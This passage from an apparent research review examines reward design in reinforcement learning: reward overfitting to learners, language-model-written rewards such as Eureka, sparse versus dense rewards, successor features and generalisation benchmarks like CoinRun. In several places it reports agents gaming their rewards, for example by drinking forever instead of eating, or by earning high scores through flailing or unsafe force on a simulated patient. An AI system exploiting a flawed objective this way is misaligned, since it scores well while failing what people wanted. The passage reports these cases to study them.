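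Booth and colleagues used a version of Hungry-Thirsty with episodes of 200 steps. Each reward is a list of four numbers, and the agent receives the first when it is hungry and thirsty, the second when it is only hungry, the third when it is only thirsty, and the fourth when it is neither. The sparse reward, [0, 0, 1, 1], matches the task metric exactly.

They trained agents with 5,196 such rewards using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state. They ranked the rewards by the total number of steps the agents spent fed during training. Then they changed the discount rate γ, or the learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the estimates), and ranked the rewards again. They also compared Q-learning with three deep reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN. Deep reinforcement learning takes minutes per agent, so for this comparison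 they used a smaller set of 107 rewards written by experts.

The table gives Kendall's correlation between pairs of rankings, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| What changed | Settings compared | Number of rewards | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount rate | 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount rate | 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
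| Learning rate | 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm | PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm | PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Algorithm | PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| Algorithm | A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| Algorithm | DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| Algorithm | A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

These correlations are very low. A correlation of 0.12 means that the two rankings agree on which of two randomly chosen rewards is better about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For PPO and A2C, they agree about 62% of the time. Of the rewards the experts had written, the sparse one worked best with both of these algorithms.

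In one of the clearest cases, the reward was [−1, −1, −1, 0.1]. Over 1,000 training runs at each setting, agents spent an average of about 94,000 steps fed when the discount factor γ was 0.8 and about 13,000 when it was 0.99. A likely reason is that a reward of −1 at every step adds up to −5 when γ is 0.8 and −100 when it is 0.99. If the agent's value estimates start near zero, they have much further to move when γ is 0.99.

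These correlations may overstate the problem, however. Each reward's score is an average of only ten runs, and chance differences between runs push a correlation towards zero. Changing γ can also change which policy is best, as it would for the checkpoint robot, so part of the discount rate's effect may be unrelated to how well the algorithm learns. A designer also cares more about which rewards rank highest than about the order of thousands of mediocre ones.

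Booth and colleagues partly addressed this by rerunning selected comparisons with many more agents. They compared the best reward for one setting, in that setting, with the top three from another, and it was significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons. In the two exceptions, the best reward for γ = 0.99 did at least as well as the supposedly best rewards for 0.8 and 0.5, so some rewards carry over between settings.

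The repeated runs also weakened one of the most dramatic results. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN agents first averaged 232,055 steps fed and A2C agents averaged 107. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference is still large and is good evidence that reward overfitting happens, but the first comparison exaggerated its size.

### Thirty experts and one small grid

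To see whether people overfit rewards in practice, Booth and colleagues gave 30 participants an hour to train the best Hungry-Thirsty agent they could. The participants came from four American research universities, and most were PhD students. They chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and the ten with the best agents received a $10 bonus. The food and water moved to new corners whenever someone trained a new agent, and the reward was supposed to work for every placement.

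All the available algorithms could learn the task from the sparse reward, but 97% of participants shaped the reward. On average, each tried about four rewards.

The researchers then trained new agents with every reward each participant had tried, using standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. They counted a participant's final choice as overfit if another of that person's rewards did much better with at least one of the three algorithms. By this measure, 15 of the 22 eligible participants overfit. One of them had tried a reward with which DDQN agents were fed for 138,092 steps, but submitted another with which they were fed for 1,031.

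This measure is quite easy to meet, since a rejected reward only has to beat the final one with one of the three algorithms. When Booth and colleagues compared averages over the three algorithms instead, nearly half of the participants (11 of 24) still overfit.

Some of the submitted rewards were also wrong regardless of the algorithm. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each reward and checked whether it performed as well as the best policy for the sparse reward. It did for 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 14 (47%) when they were as far apart as possible. At least 11 people had therefore written a reward that was right in an easy layout but wrong in a hard one. These were the designers' own mistakes, unlike the omission in Lavaland.

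One participant's reward was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. The agent receives 0.5 for each step it is hungry but not thirsty, so it can keep collecting that reward by staying at the water and drinking, without ever eating. It can also walk to the food, eat until it gets thirsty, and walk back to drink. In the participant's 4 × 4 grid, the food is three steps from the water in the easiest layout and nine in the hardest.

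The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, so its chance of arriving still able to eat is 0.9³ ≈ 73% over three steps and 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% over nine. An agent that arrives in time eats ten meals on average before it becomes thirsty. The averages below assume that it turns back as soon as it becomes thirsty, and they ignore discounting.

| | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
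| Chance of arriving able to eat | 73% | 39% |
| Meals per round trip | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| Steps per round trip | 13.7 | 17.1 |
| Reward per step for making the trips | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Reward per step for staying at the water | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the easy layout, the agent earns more reward by making the trips, so it behaves as intended. In the hard layout, it earns more by staying at the water, so it never eats and scores zero on the task metric. The sparse reward can't fail this way because it gives no reward for standing at the water. Adding a potential-based bonus to the sparse reward would also have been safe.

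The participant who wrote this reward had noticed the danger during the session, saying that the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". Only 30% of participants said anything about how rewards add up over time, while 83% set the numbers by ranking how good each situation seemed. Another participant reasoned that being hungry but not thirsty was better than being thirsty but fed, and gave the first situation 0.3 and the second −0.35, which made drinking forever the best policy.

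The ranking reasonably orders situations by how close they are to success. But the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so it can gain by staying in any situation with a positive reward, much as the checkpoint robot gained by circling.

An hour with an unfamiliar grid isn't much like a real project, and professional engineers with more time might catch more of these errors. But the task had only 12 possible layouts and four numbers in its reward. Most real tasks have far more of both, and nobody can calculate the best policy for them to check the reward against.

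### Rewards written by language models

If people are bad at this kind of trial and error, software might do it better. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, handed the job to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. Their system works in a loop:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the source code of the environment, with any existing reward removed, and writes 16 reward functions as Python code.
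2. PPO trains an agent with each reward that runs, and the system scores each agent on the task metric.
3. The system keeps the best reward and writes a summary of how each of its terms changed during training.
4. The language model uses the summary to write 16 revised rewards, and the process continues for five rounds.

Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times for each task, allowing for 400 candidate rewards, about a hundred times as many as Booth's participants tried. They tested Eureka on 29 tasks with simulated robots, including four-legged robots, drones and pairs of human-like hands. Its rewards beat the benchmarks' expert-written rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The comparison favoured the experts in one respect, because the benchmarks' PPO settings had been chosen to work well with the experts' rewards.

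However, Ma and colleagues tested Eureka's rewards with the same algorithm, settings and tasks that Eureka had used to search for them. They cite Booth's finding that a reward's success depends on the algorithm, and they designed the summaries partly to help the language model fit the reward to PPO. The results are therefore strong evidence that automated search can find better rewards for a given learner. But a reward chosen from hundreds of candidates for its score with one learner could easily be overfit to that learner, and Ma and colleagues did not test the rewards with another algorithm.

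How well a reward works may depend heavily on the learner. One experiment used a Eureka reward to train a simulated hand to spin a pen. A policy trained from scratch never completed a rotation, but one that had first practised turning the pen to random positions learned to spin it many times in a row.

Automated search also relies on the task metric being right. When Ma and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to run, the metric was forward speed. They compared the fastest runner with a slower one whose reward they had revised using a person's written comments. Of 20 people who watched videos of both, 15 preferred the slower one.

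### Comparing the automated methods

Many researchers have since published variations on this loop, usually testing their own changes on their own choice of tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which came out in October, compares six of these methods under matched conditions. Iterative reward design means proposing a reward, training an agent with it, looking at the result and revising the reward. (Researchers shorten it to IRD, which is confusing because they use the same abbreviation for inverse reward design.)

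The comparison covered 21 simulated tasks in four groups: robot arms handling objects, simple walking and balancing machines, robots that help care for people, and humanoids. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and five of the six methods could train 40 agents per search. REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards instead of a single top reward, did best overall, and the other methods were hard to tell apart.

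The researchers then took 30 individual design choices, some from earlier papers and some of their own, and switched them on separately in three of the methods. Only four clearly helped:

- judging each reward by the version of the agent that earned the highest return under it during training, instead of the final version
- giving the language model its feedback in summarised form
- scoring rewards by task success
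- showing the language model the last four turns of the search.

Most of the other choices had small or inconclusive effects, including giving the language model the environment's source code or tips on reward engineering. Choices that seem sensible, or that worked in the paper that introduced them, often didn't help on other tasks or with other methods. So the procedure for designing rewards can also be overfit to the tasks and methods it was developed on.

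A simple recipe did transfer to new tasks. The researchers started from one of the six methods, tried 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks and kept the best. This version ranks rewards by asking a model that can read images to judge video frames of the agent. A second version differs only in ranking them with the benchmark's own signal. Across all 21 tasks, the version using the benchmark's signal came first and the version using the image-reading model came second. Both kept their places when the researchers excluded every task they had used during development.

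The general algorithm for producing task-specific rewards transferred, but each task still got its own reward and its own newly trained agent. The result does weaken the complaint about labour, since nobody had to write or tune a reward by hand for each of the 21 tasks.

The study can't show how often rewards overfit to a learner, because each group of tasks used one fixed learning algorithm. For the robot arms, the researchers chose PPO with its default settings because a stronger learner solves several of those tasks under almost any reasonable reward, which would have hidden the differences between rewards. This fits what Sorg and colleagues found with agents that planned further ahead.

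### High scores for strange behaviour

Two of the researchers also watched 257 clips of trained agents and rated whether each agent had completed its task and, for most clips, whether its behaviour looked natural. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling. The raters judged all nine unnatural, with the robots flailing their limbs as they moved forward.

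The fault was in the benchmark's reward, which people had written, and not in reinforcement learning's tendency to find odd solutions. To check this, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, without training. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned rewards comparable to those of the trained agents. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch also scored well on its benchmark reward, while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

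Two raters are too few to settle what counts as natural behaviour, especially as both were authors who knew the study's purpose. They agreed only moderately on naturalness across all the tasks, with a correlation of 0.54. The humanoids were much easier to judge, and 70 of their 73 ratings were the lowest possible score for naturalness. A larger panel would very probably also have judged their flailing unnatural.

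As in Eureka's running experiment, the search found rewards that produced high scores, but the scores were poor measures of what people wanted. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that stronger search will widen the gap between scores and what people want unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. Even though language models can write the rewards, someone still has to specify what counts as success.

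### Another learner or another environment

Researchers detect reward overfitting by training new agents on the same reward with different learning algorithms. It is easy to confuse with a generalisation gap, which they detect by moving one trained agent to a new environment.

A reward can be overfit to one algorithm without the robot failing in new rooms, and the reverse is also possible. If the door robot's reward works only with PPO, the reward is overfit to PPO, but a robot trained with PPO in five hundred different rooms may still find the door in rooms it has never seen. If every algorithm learns well from the arrival reward but all the robots memorise a single room, they fail in other rooms even though the reward isn't overfit to any algorithm.

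The low correlations in Booth and colleagues' rankings are therefore not evidence that tuned rewards make trained agents generalise poorly. Their definition of a learning context includes the environment, but the rankings compare only algorithms and settings, in one gridworld. The experts' invalid rewards come closer to supporting the critics' claim, because the best policy for those rewards fails when the layout changes. But that policy was calculated separately for each layout, and no trained network was tested on a layout it hadn't seen.

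Reward overfitting can still distort research on generalisation. Suppose a team adds a new component to an algorithm, tunes the reward until it all works, and then removes the component to measure its contribution. Performance may drop simply because the team tuned the reward with the component in place. Similarly, one algorithm may appear to generalise better than another because its developers chose the reward.

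Booth and colleagues recommend that researchers define two versions of the reward. The first states the task and stays fixed, so that everyone measures success in the same way. Researchers can tune the second for each algorithm, as they would the learning rate. A fair test of whether a reward harms generalisation would also need to repeat the comparison with more than one algorithm, because a reward that looks harmful with PPO might be harmless with DDQN.

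## Experiments that change the reward and keep the environment

A designed reward might make an agent generalise badly even if its formula is correct and suits the learning algorithm. Outside language models, few experiments come close to testing this by changing only the reward, and their results disagree.

### Two ways a correct reward could do harm

One proposed explanation is that dense rewards reduce exploration. If the door robot earns a reward for every centimetre of progress, it soon settles on one route and rarely visits the rest of the room, so it has not learned another route to use when somebody blocks the first. A robot with a sparse reward has to wander before it finds the door, and it may learn more about the room on the way.

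The other explanation is that a network that estimates values only has to tell apart states with different values. Suppose the door always stands next to a red cabinet. The robot can predict its return from the cabinet alone, so training does not require the network to represent the door itself or the window on the opposite wall. If somebody then moves the cabinet or asks the robot to go to the window, the network lacks the features it needs.

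If task-specific rewards harm generalisation by reducing exploration, agents trained on dense rewards should generalise worse than those trained on sparse ones. Any single reward could be harmful, however sparse, if the cause is instead a loss of features, and the natural remedy would then be to train on many rewards or on none.

### A trail of apples

In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) set out to test the exploration explanation on children and artificial agents. They built mazes in DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional environment for training agents, and gave children aged four to six a controller with the same four actions an agent would have. Some children followed a trail of apples, which served as a dense reward, to a goal. Others explored without apples. All of them then had to find the goal without apples, and then find it again with the main route blocked.

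The researchers predicted that children and reinforcement learning agents would behave alike. They expected those who had followed the apples to find the goal faster at first but take longer once the route was blocked, and thought some agents might never find the goal. They report only preliminary results from children on this task, and none from agents.

The children explored less when there were apples, as predicted. But this did not hurt their performance when the main route was blocked, which surprised the researchers.

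A related experiment in the same paper had a similar outcome. Children first explored a maze freely and then searched it for a sweet. Those who had explored least, covering about 22% of the maze, took 95 steps on average to find the sweet, while those who had covered up to 71% took 66. When the direct route was blocked, however, Kosoy and colleagues found no correlation between earlier exploration and the number of steps. Even the difference with the route open is weak evidence that exploration helped, since children who explore a lot may simply be better at navigating mazes.

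Some evidence suggests that dense rewards reduce exploration in children, but it doesn't show that they make children worse at coping with change. Young children also have years of practice at finding their way around obstacles. An agent that starts with random weights has no such practice, so dense rewards might harm it more.

### Switching rewards during training

Experiments on agents give the exploration explanation more support, though they don't show that sparse rewards are better than dense ones. Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) took the idea for *From Sparse to Dense* from toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue particular goals. They compared four reward schedules: sparse throughout, dense throughout, sparse then dense, and dense then sparse. They describe the dense reward as the sparse one plus a potential-based bonus, which should leave the best policy unchanged.

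One test used ViZDoom, an environment based on the first-person shooter Doom. The agent had to walk to the correct one of two objects in a square room. It trained in rooms with three wall textures, and the researchers tested it in rooms with three new ones. Agents that switched from sparse to dense rewards did best in both the training rooms and the new ones.

Another test used a cross-shaped maze in Minecraft with three possible goals. The researchers trained agents on two of the goals and tested them on all three. The table gives the agents' scores. For each schedule that switches, it shows the result from the best of three switching times.

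| Reward during training | Goal 0 | Goal 1 | Goal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse throughout | 64.9 | 57.8 | 57.3 |
| Dense throughout | 67.3 | 69.5 | 57.5 |
| Sparse, then dense | 81.9 | 77.2 | 63.6 |
| Dense, then sparse | 64.0 | 57.3 | 57.3 |

Agents that switched from a sparse to a dense reward had the highest score at every goal. But agents with a dense reward throughout did at least as well as those with a sparse reward throughout, and clearly better at goal 1, which suggests that dense rewards are not harmful in themselves. A period of free exploration before the dense reward begins seems to help.

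The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the sparse-to-dense schedule had three chances to score well and each constant reward had only one. At goal 2, the latest of the three switching times scored 57.6, almost the same as the dense reward alone. The extra chances can't fully explain the benefit, though, because the dense-to-sparse schedule also had three and never beat the dense reward.

The dense rewards also gave extra guidance only near the goal. In the Minecraft maze, the agent earned a bonus of 0.001 for moving closer to the goal, but only within five blocks of it. In ViZDoom, the bonus applied within 100 units of the target on a map 700 units wide. For most of the journey, agents with the dense reward had no more guidance than those with the sparse one. A reward that guided the agent all the way might restrict exploration more. Even so, when Park and colleagues plotted routes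 through another Minecraft maze, the agents with a dense reward moved more directly and explored less.

Park and colleagues also offer an explanation based on *wide minima*, which are settings of the network's weights where small changes increase the loss only slightly. Some earlier research links wide minima to better generalisation. They measure sharpness as the largest increase in loss that a small change to the weights can cause, so a lower number means a wider minimum. In a simulated moon landing, sharpness was 7.5 for the best sparse-to-dense agents and 8.7 for agents with a dense reward throughout, but it was 27 and 1,232 with the other two switching times. These results don't clearly show that the schedule reliably produces wide minima.

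A purely sparse reward can also fail completely. On a task where a robot arm had to reach random positions, agents with a sparse reward scored 0, compared with 64 for a dense reward and 94 for the best sparse-to-dense schedule.

An earlier experiment supported the opposite order. In *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot arm to reach for a block and, in a harder task, to lift it. A neural network estimated the block's position from a single camera, and the dense reward depended on this estimate, which was off by about 1.4 centimetres on average. The sparse reward for reaching depended on whether the gripper had actually touched the block.

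On the lifting task, agents succeeded 60% of the time with the sparse reward, 65% with the dense reward and 99% when the reward switched from dense to sparse. The researchers also rotated the camera by 10 degrees, which made the position estimates much worse. Success on the reaching task then fell to 33% with the sparse reward but stayed at 100% when the reward switched from dense to sparse.

The camera was already rotated while the agents learned, so this isn't a test of generalisation to new conditions. It does help explain why the two studies favour opposite schedules. Luo and colleagues had a dense reward that was often wrong, so agents benefited from finishing training on an accurate sparse one. Park and colleagues calculated their dense reward from exact positions, so agents could safely finish on it. The better order probably depends on what is wrong with the dense reward.

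### A dense reward that transferred better

In a recent robotics experiment, a reward with more hand-written terms transferred better, contrary to what critics would expect. Pan, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *SA-VLA*, used reinforcement learning to further train a vision-language-action model, a pretrained network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. They tested it on LIBERO-PLUS, a simulated benchmark that moves the camera and changes the starting positions.

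The sparse reward came only when the robot finished its task. The dense version added a reward for progress at each step:

r_t = λ(d_{t−1} − d_t)

Here d is the distance from the gripper to the object while the robot is reaching, and from the object to its destination while the robot is placing it. After the robot lets go, the sign reverses, so the robot earns a reward for moving its gripper away. The constant λ sets the size of the reward.

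The researchers had also given the model extra features describing the scene's three-dimensional layout. The table shows success under the changed conditions.

| Further training | Extra spatial features | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 81.00% |
| None | Yes | 83.25% |
| Sparse reward | Yes | 77.50% |
| Dense reward | Yes | 83.00% |
| Dense reward and a new exploration method | Yes | 83.75% |

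With the same features, the dense reward did 5.5 points better than the sparse one. But reinforcement learning barely improved on the starting model. The sparse reward reduced success by almost six points, and the dense reward prevented most of this loss.

Pan and colleagues argue that a sparse reward gives little information about which movements helped, so the updates to the network are noisy and overwrite what it had already learned about space. If they are right, a reward can destroy useful features, but the simpler, sparse reward destroyed more of them. This result doesn't contradict the one from the Minecraft maze, because exploration matters less for a robot that can already do most of its tasks.

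The dense reward may transfer well because the researchers defined it using only the distances between the gripper, the object and the destination, so it still applies when their positions change. Like a potential-based bonus, it also gives the robot no net reward for moving back and forth within the reaching phase. The researchers still had to divide the task into phases, and the reward requires exact positions, which a simulator provides but which are hard to measure in a real kitchen.

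This evidence is fairly weak because the experiment used only two random seeds per setting. The robot had also practised on a small sample of the changed layouts (three examples for each of 60 combinations of task and disturbance), so they were not entirely new. Pan and colleagues also report faster and steadier training with the dense reward in a zero-shot version of the test.

### Moving the reward instead of the agent

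Designers can also learn a reward from demonstrations instead of writing one, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *BC-IRL* that learned rewards can be very narrow too, which suggests that writing rewards by hand is not the only reason they generalise poorly.

They compared their method with AIRL, an established method that learns to tell an expert's behaviour from an agent's. AIRL tends to give a high reward near the demonstrated routes and a low one everywhere else. BC-IRL instead trains the reward by its results:

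1. An agent updates its policy to earn more of the current reward.
2. The algorithm compares the agent's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states.
3. It works out how a change in the reward would have changed the policy, and adjusts the reward so that the next policy will match the expert more closely.

In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target. The researchers learned rewards from 100 demonstrations with targets inside a cube 0.2 metres wide, then enlarged the cube to 0.25 metres (easy), 0.4 metres (medium) or 0.55 metres (hard). With the larger cube, they either trained a new agent using the learned reward or tested the old agent without further training.

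| What they moved to the new targets | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL's reward, with a new agent | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| AIRL's reward, with a new agent | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| BC-IRL's old agent | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| AIRL's old agent | 89% | 57% | 38% |

Both methods had succeeded at least 96% of the time in the original cube, so the difference between them only became large in the hard setting. It remained when the researchers removed every target from the original region, with 78% success for BC-IRL's reward and 34% for AIRL's. The environment and the learning algorithm were the same, so this is good evidence that the reward can determine whether an agent that trains in new conditions succeeds there. But the new agents could practise on the hard targets and the old ones couldn't, so the table isn't a fair test of whether rewards generalise better than policies.

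A narrow reward may slow learning without making the task impossible. In a simpler experiment, an agent had to move to the centre of a flat surface from unfamiliar starting points. After 5 million training steps, agents trained with AIRL's reward finished at an average squared distance of 0.53 from the goal, compared with 0.04 for agents trained with BC-IRL's. After 15 million steps, the average for AIRL had fallen to 0.08. The AIRL agents eventually found one of the demonstrated routes and followed it to the goal.

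Szot and colleagues also compared their learned reward with two hand-written ones on a version of this task with an obstacle in the way. With a sparse reward for reaching the goal, the agent got no closer to it. With the learned reward it got closer, and with a hand-written dense reward it did best. The dense reward was d_{t−1} − d_t, the reduction in straight-line distance to the goal, which is the same idea that Pan and colleagues used for their robot.

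This is one small task, and its designers knew what mattered. Hand-written rewards can generalise well when somebody finds the right quantity to measure. The learned reward needed demonstrations but not this insight, which may be a greater advantage on tasks where nobody can write a good formula.

### Simple and complicated rewards for walking

*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess et al., 2017) trained simulated bodies to cross ground with hurdles, gaps and walls, using a simple reward based mainly on forward progress. The agents learned to run, jump, crouch and turn, although no term in the reward described these movements.

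*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee et al., 2020) took almost the opposite approach to the reward. It trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, with a weighted sum of hand-tuned terms for how well the robot followed commands, how it lifted its feet, whether its body hit anything, and how smooth and forceful its movements were. The controller trained entirely in simulation, on rigid ground with randomly generated hills, steps and stairs. The real robot then walked through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water without further training.

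Lee's robot is strong evidence that an agent trained with a heavily engineered reward can work outside the setting it trained in. It walked on mud and snow, which give way underfoot, although it had trained in a simulation where the ground was always firm. Heess's agents show that a simple reward can sometimes produce complicated behaviour.

But neither experiment isolates the effect of the reward, because neither team trained matching agents on the same terrain with a different reward. Lee's robot might have walked even better with fewer reward terms, or might never have learned to walk. Its controller also used a history of recent sensor readings to adjust to the ground, and learned from a teacher policy that had direct information about the simulated terrain. Both teams varied the terrain a great deal, which could explain why the robots walked robustly under either reward.

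### Separating the goal from the environment

A more radical cure is to train the agent without any task reward, so that it learns about its environment first and receives a goal afterwards. Successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, show how this can work. We describe each state s by a list of features φ(s) and assume that every reward we might want is a weighted sum of them:

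r(s) = φ(s) · w

Inverse reward design used the same kind of formula. The weights w define the task. Now suppose an agent in state s takes action a, then follows some policy and passes through states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. Its expected return is

Q(s, a) = E[φ(s₁) · w + γφ(s₂) · w + γ²φ(s₃) · w + …]

The weights are the same at every step, so we can take them outside the sum:

Q(s, a) = E[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

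The vector ψ holds the successor features, which are the discounted total of each feature the agent expects to encounter. It depends on the environment and the policy, but it doesn't contain the reward. The agent can therefore learn ψ before anybody chooses a task, using a version of the Bellman equation with features in place of rewards:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s₁) + γψ(s₁, a₁)]

Suppose the door robot stands in a corridor with the door three steps to its right and a window two steps to its left. One feature equals 1 when the robot arrives at the door, and the other equals 1 when it arrives at the window. The episode ends at the door, and γ is 0.9. The robot has two policies. The direct policy goes straight to the door, so ψ = (0.9², 0) = (0.81, 0). The detour policy reaches the window on the second step and the door on the seventh, so ψ = (0.9⁶, 0.9) ≈ (0.53, 0.90).

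To evaluate both policies on a new task, the robot only has to multiply by that task's weights.

| Task | Weights (door, window) | Direct | Detour | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the door | (1, 0) | 0.81 | 0.53 | Direct |
| Visit the window | (0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.90 | Detour |
| Reach the door, with a bonus for the window | (1, 0.5) | 0.81 | 0.98 | Detour |
| Reach the door and avoid the window | (1, −1) | 0.81 | −0.37 | Direct |

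The robot needs no further training between rows. An ordinary agent trained only to reach the door would have learned the number 0.81, which contains no information about the window.

Successor features help with new goals in a familiar environment, but only within limits. If the robot must now find a fire extinguisher and no feature describes one, no choice of weights can express the task. The best policy for a new task may also be one the robot never learned. Successor features help much less in a new environment. If somebody builds a wall across the corridor, ψ is out of date because it records where each policy led before the wall was there.

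### From curiosity to a task

By 2021, researchers had proposed many ways to train agents without a task reward but had no common test for them. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) created the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*) to provide one. They were motivated by a view very close to the critique, that agents had remained narrow because each still optimised a single external reward.

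In the benchmark, an agent first trains for up to 2 million steps in an environment with no task reward. It generates its own *intrinsic* reward, such as its error in predicting the output of a fixed random network. This error is largest in unfamiliar states, so rewarding it encourages the agent to explore. The agent then has 100,000 steps to learn a task using that task's reward. There are 12 tasks, four each for a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. A score of 100% means matching an agent that trained on the task itself for 2 million steps.

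Laskin and colleagues tested eight pretraining methods, and none solved the benchmark. When agents had to learn from camera images, the best method scored 39%, compared with 18% for the same learning algorithm without pretraining. Pretraining helped, but agents trained on the task did far better. Those agents had 20 times as many steps with the task reward, which put the pretrained agents at a disadvantage.

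In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) raised the score to 93.59%. Their explanation for the earlier failures supports the idea that a network keeps only what its reward requires. In an ordinary agent, every part that carries over from pretraining was trained on an intrinsic reward, such as curiosity. The features that help the agent earn that reward may be of little use for walking.

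Rajeswar and colleagues therefore used a world model, a network that learns to predict the result of each action. These predictions remain useful when the reward changes, so the researchers kept the world model for every task. They always discarded the network that estimated values, because it had learned them from the curiosity reward. They kept the policy only for tasks with dense rewards. On the arm's sparse tasks, a policy that kept moving away from its starting position could miss the target.

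Pretraining raised scores from 28% to 77% for an earlier agent with a world model, but only from 18% to 39% for the best agent without one. The agents differed in other ways, so the world model may not explain the whole difference in improvement. The comparison is still some of the better evidence that what an agent learns to predict affects how easily it can adapt to a new task.

In this benchmark, the robot's body and surroundings stay almost the same between pretraining and the task, and only the goal changes, so a high score is not evidence that the agent would cope in an unfamiliar environment. Rajeswar and colleagues also altered the environment and report that their method still performed well, but the agent could continue to learn in the altered environment.

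### New tasks without further training

Newer methods try to remove the 100,000 steps of task training as well. Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, combine successor features with features that the agent learns for itself. The method starts from recorded movements that carry no rewards:

1. It learns features that help to predict where different policies will lead.
2. It trains a whole family of policies, one for each possible set of weights, together with a network that estimates their successor features.
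3. When a user supplies example states and their rewards, it finds the weights that fit them best, w = argmin E[(r − φ(s) · w)²].
4. It runs the policy for those weights straight away.

Someone still has to provide a reward, but it only specifies the task and no longer affects what the agent learns about its environment.

Bagatella and colleagues tested the method on 65 tasks, using either camera images or direct readings of the robot's position and movement. The DeepMind Control tasks in the table mostly involve moving around, and each is scored out of 1,000. The OGBench tasks involve reaching goals in mazes or handling objects, and the table gives their average success rate.

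| Tasks | Input | TD-JEPA | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | Images | 629 | 582 |
| DeepMind Control | Direct readings | 661 | 648 |
| OGBench | Images | 41% | 42% |
| OGBench | Direct readings | 38% | 39% |

An agent can score over 600 on tasks it never trained for, which is impressive, but performance was very uneven. With images, TD-JEPA succeeded 97% of the time in one of the medium-sized mazes, but only 3% when it had to move two cubes and 2% on a puzzle. The other methods also did very badly on the cubes and the puzzle with images, so removing the task reward has not produced a general agent.

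Training on a task can still improve final performance. In each of the four DeepMind Control environments, the researchers picked the task where the pretrained agent, which had no task training, fell furthest behind an agent that learned with the task reward. They then let the pretrained agent continue learning with that reward. It caught up with TD3, a standard algorithm trained on the task from scratch, and needed much less data.

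In many of these runs, the agent still learned the task quickly when the researchers froze the part of the network that represents states. The features it had learned without a reward were often already good enough, but it still needed to learn a good enough policy for the particular task, which it did by training with a task-specific reward.

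## Experiments that keep the reward and change the environments

The main alternative to the reward explanation is that agents generalise poorly because they train in too few environments, whatever their reward. This explanation is easier to test than a claim about rewards, because all the agents maximise the same reward, so researchers can compare their returns directly.

### Levels and seeds

Games with computer-generated levels suit this test. The game builds each level from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same level. Researchers can train an agent on the levels from, say, 500 seeds and test it on levels from other seeds.

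The usual formal model is a contextual Markov decision process, which splits the state at step t into two parts:

s_t = (c, s′_t)

Here c is the context from Kirk and colleagues' framework, and s′_t is everything that changes during the episode, such as the agent's position. In a generated game, the seed determines c. The agent sees the level on its screen but not the seed. In training, c comes from a limited set, and in testing it comes from the full range.

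If the context also changes the reward, a failure on a new level might come from either the reward or the surroundings. A clean test therefore needs the same reward function in every context. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) defines context this way, so that it changes physical properties such as gravity and friction but not the reward.

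### From 100 levels to an unlimited supply

The best-known experiment of this type uses CoinRun, a game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the right. The character dies if it hits an obstacle, and the only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin.

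The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and another agent on an unlimited number of levels. They repeated the experiment five times with new sets of levels. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so agents with more levels had more varied practice but the same amount of it. The table shows the percentage of levels in which the agent reached the coin.

| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels | Gap |
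|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 points |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 18.9 points |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 12.9 points |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 1.8 points |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.3 points |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | −0.2 points |

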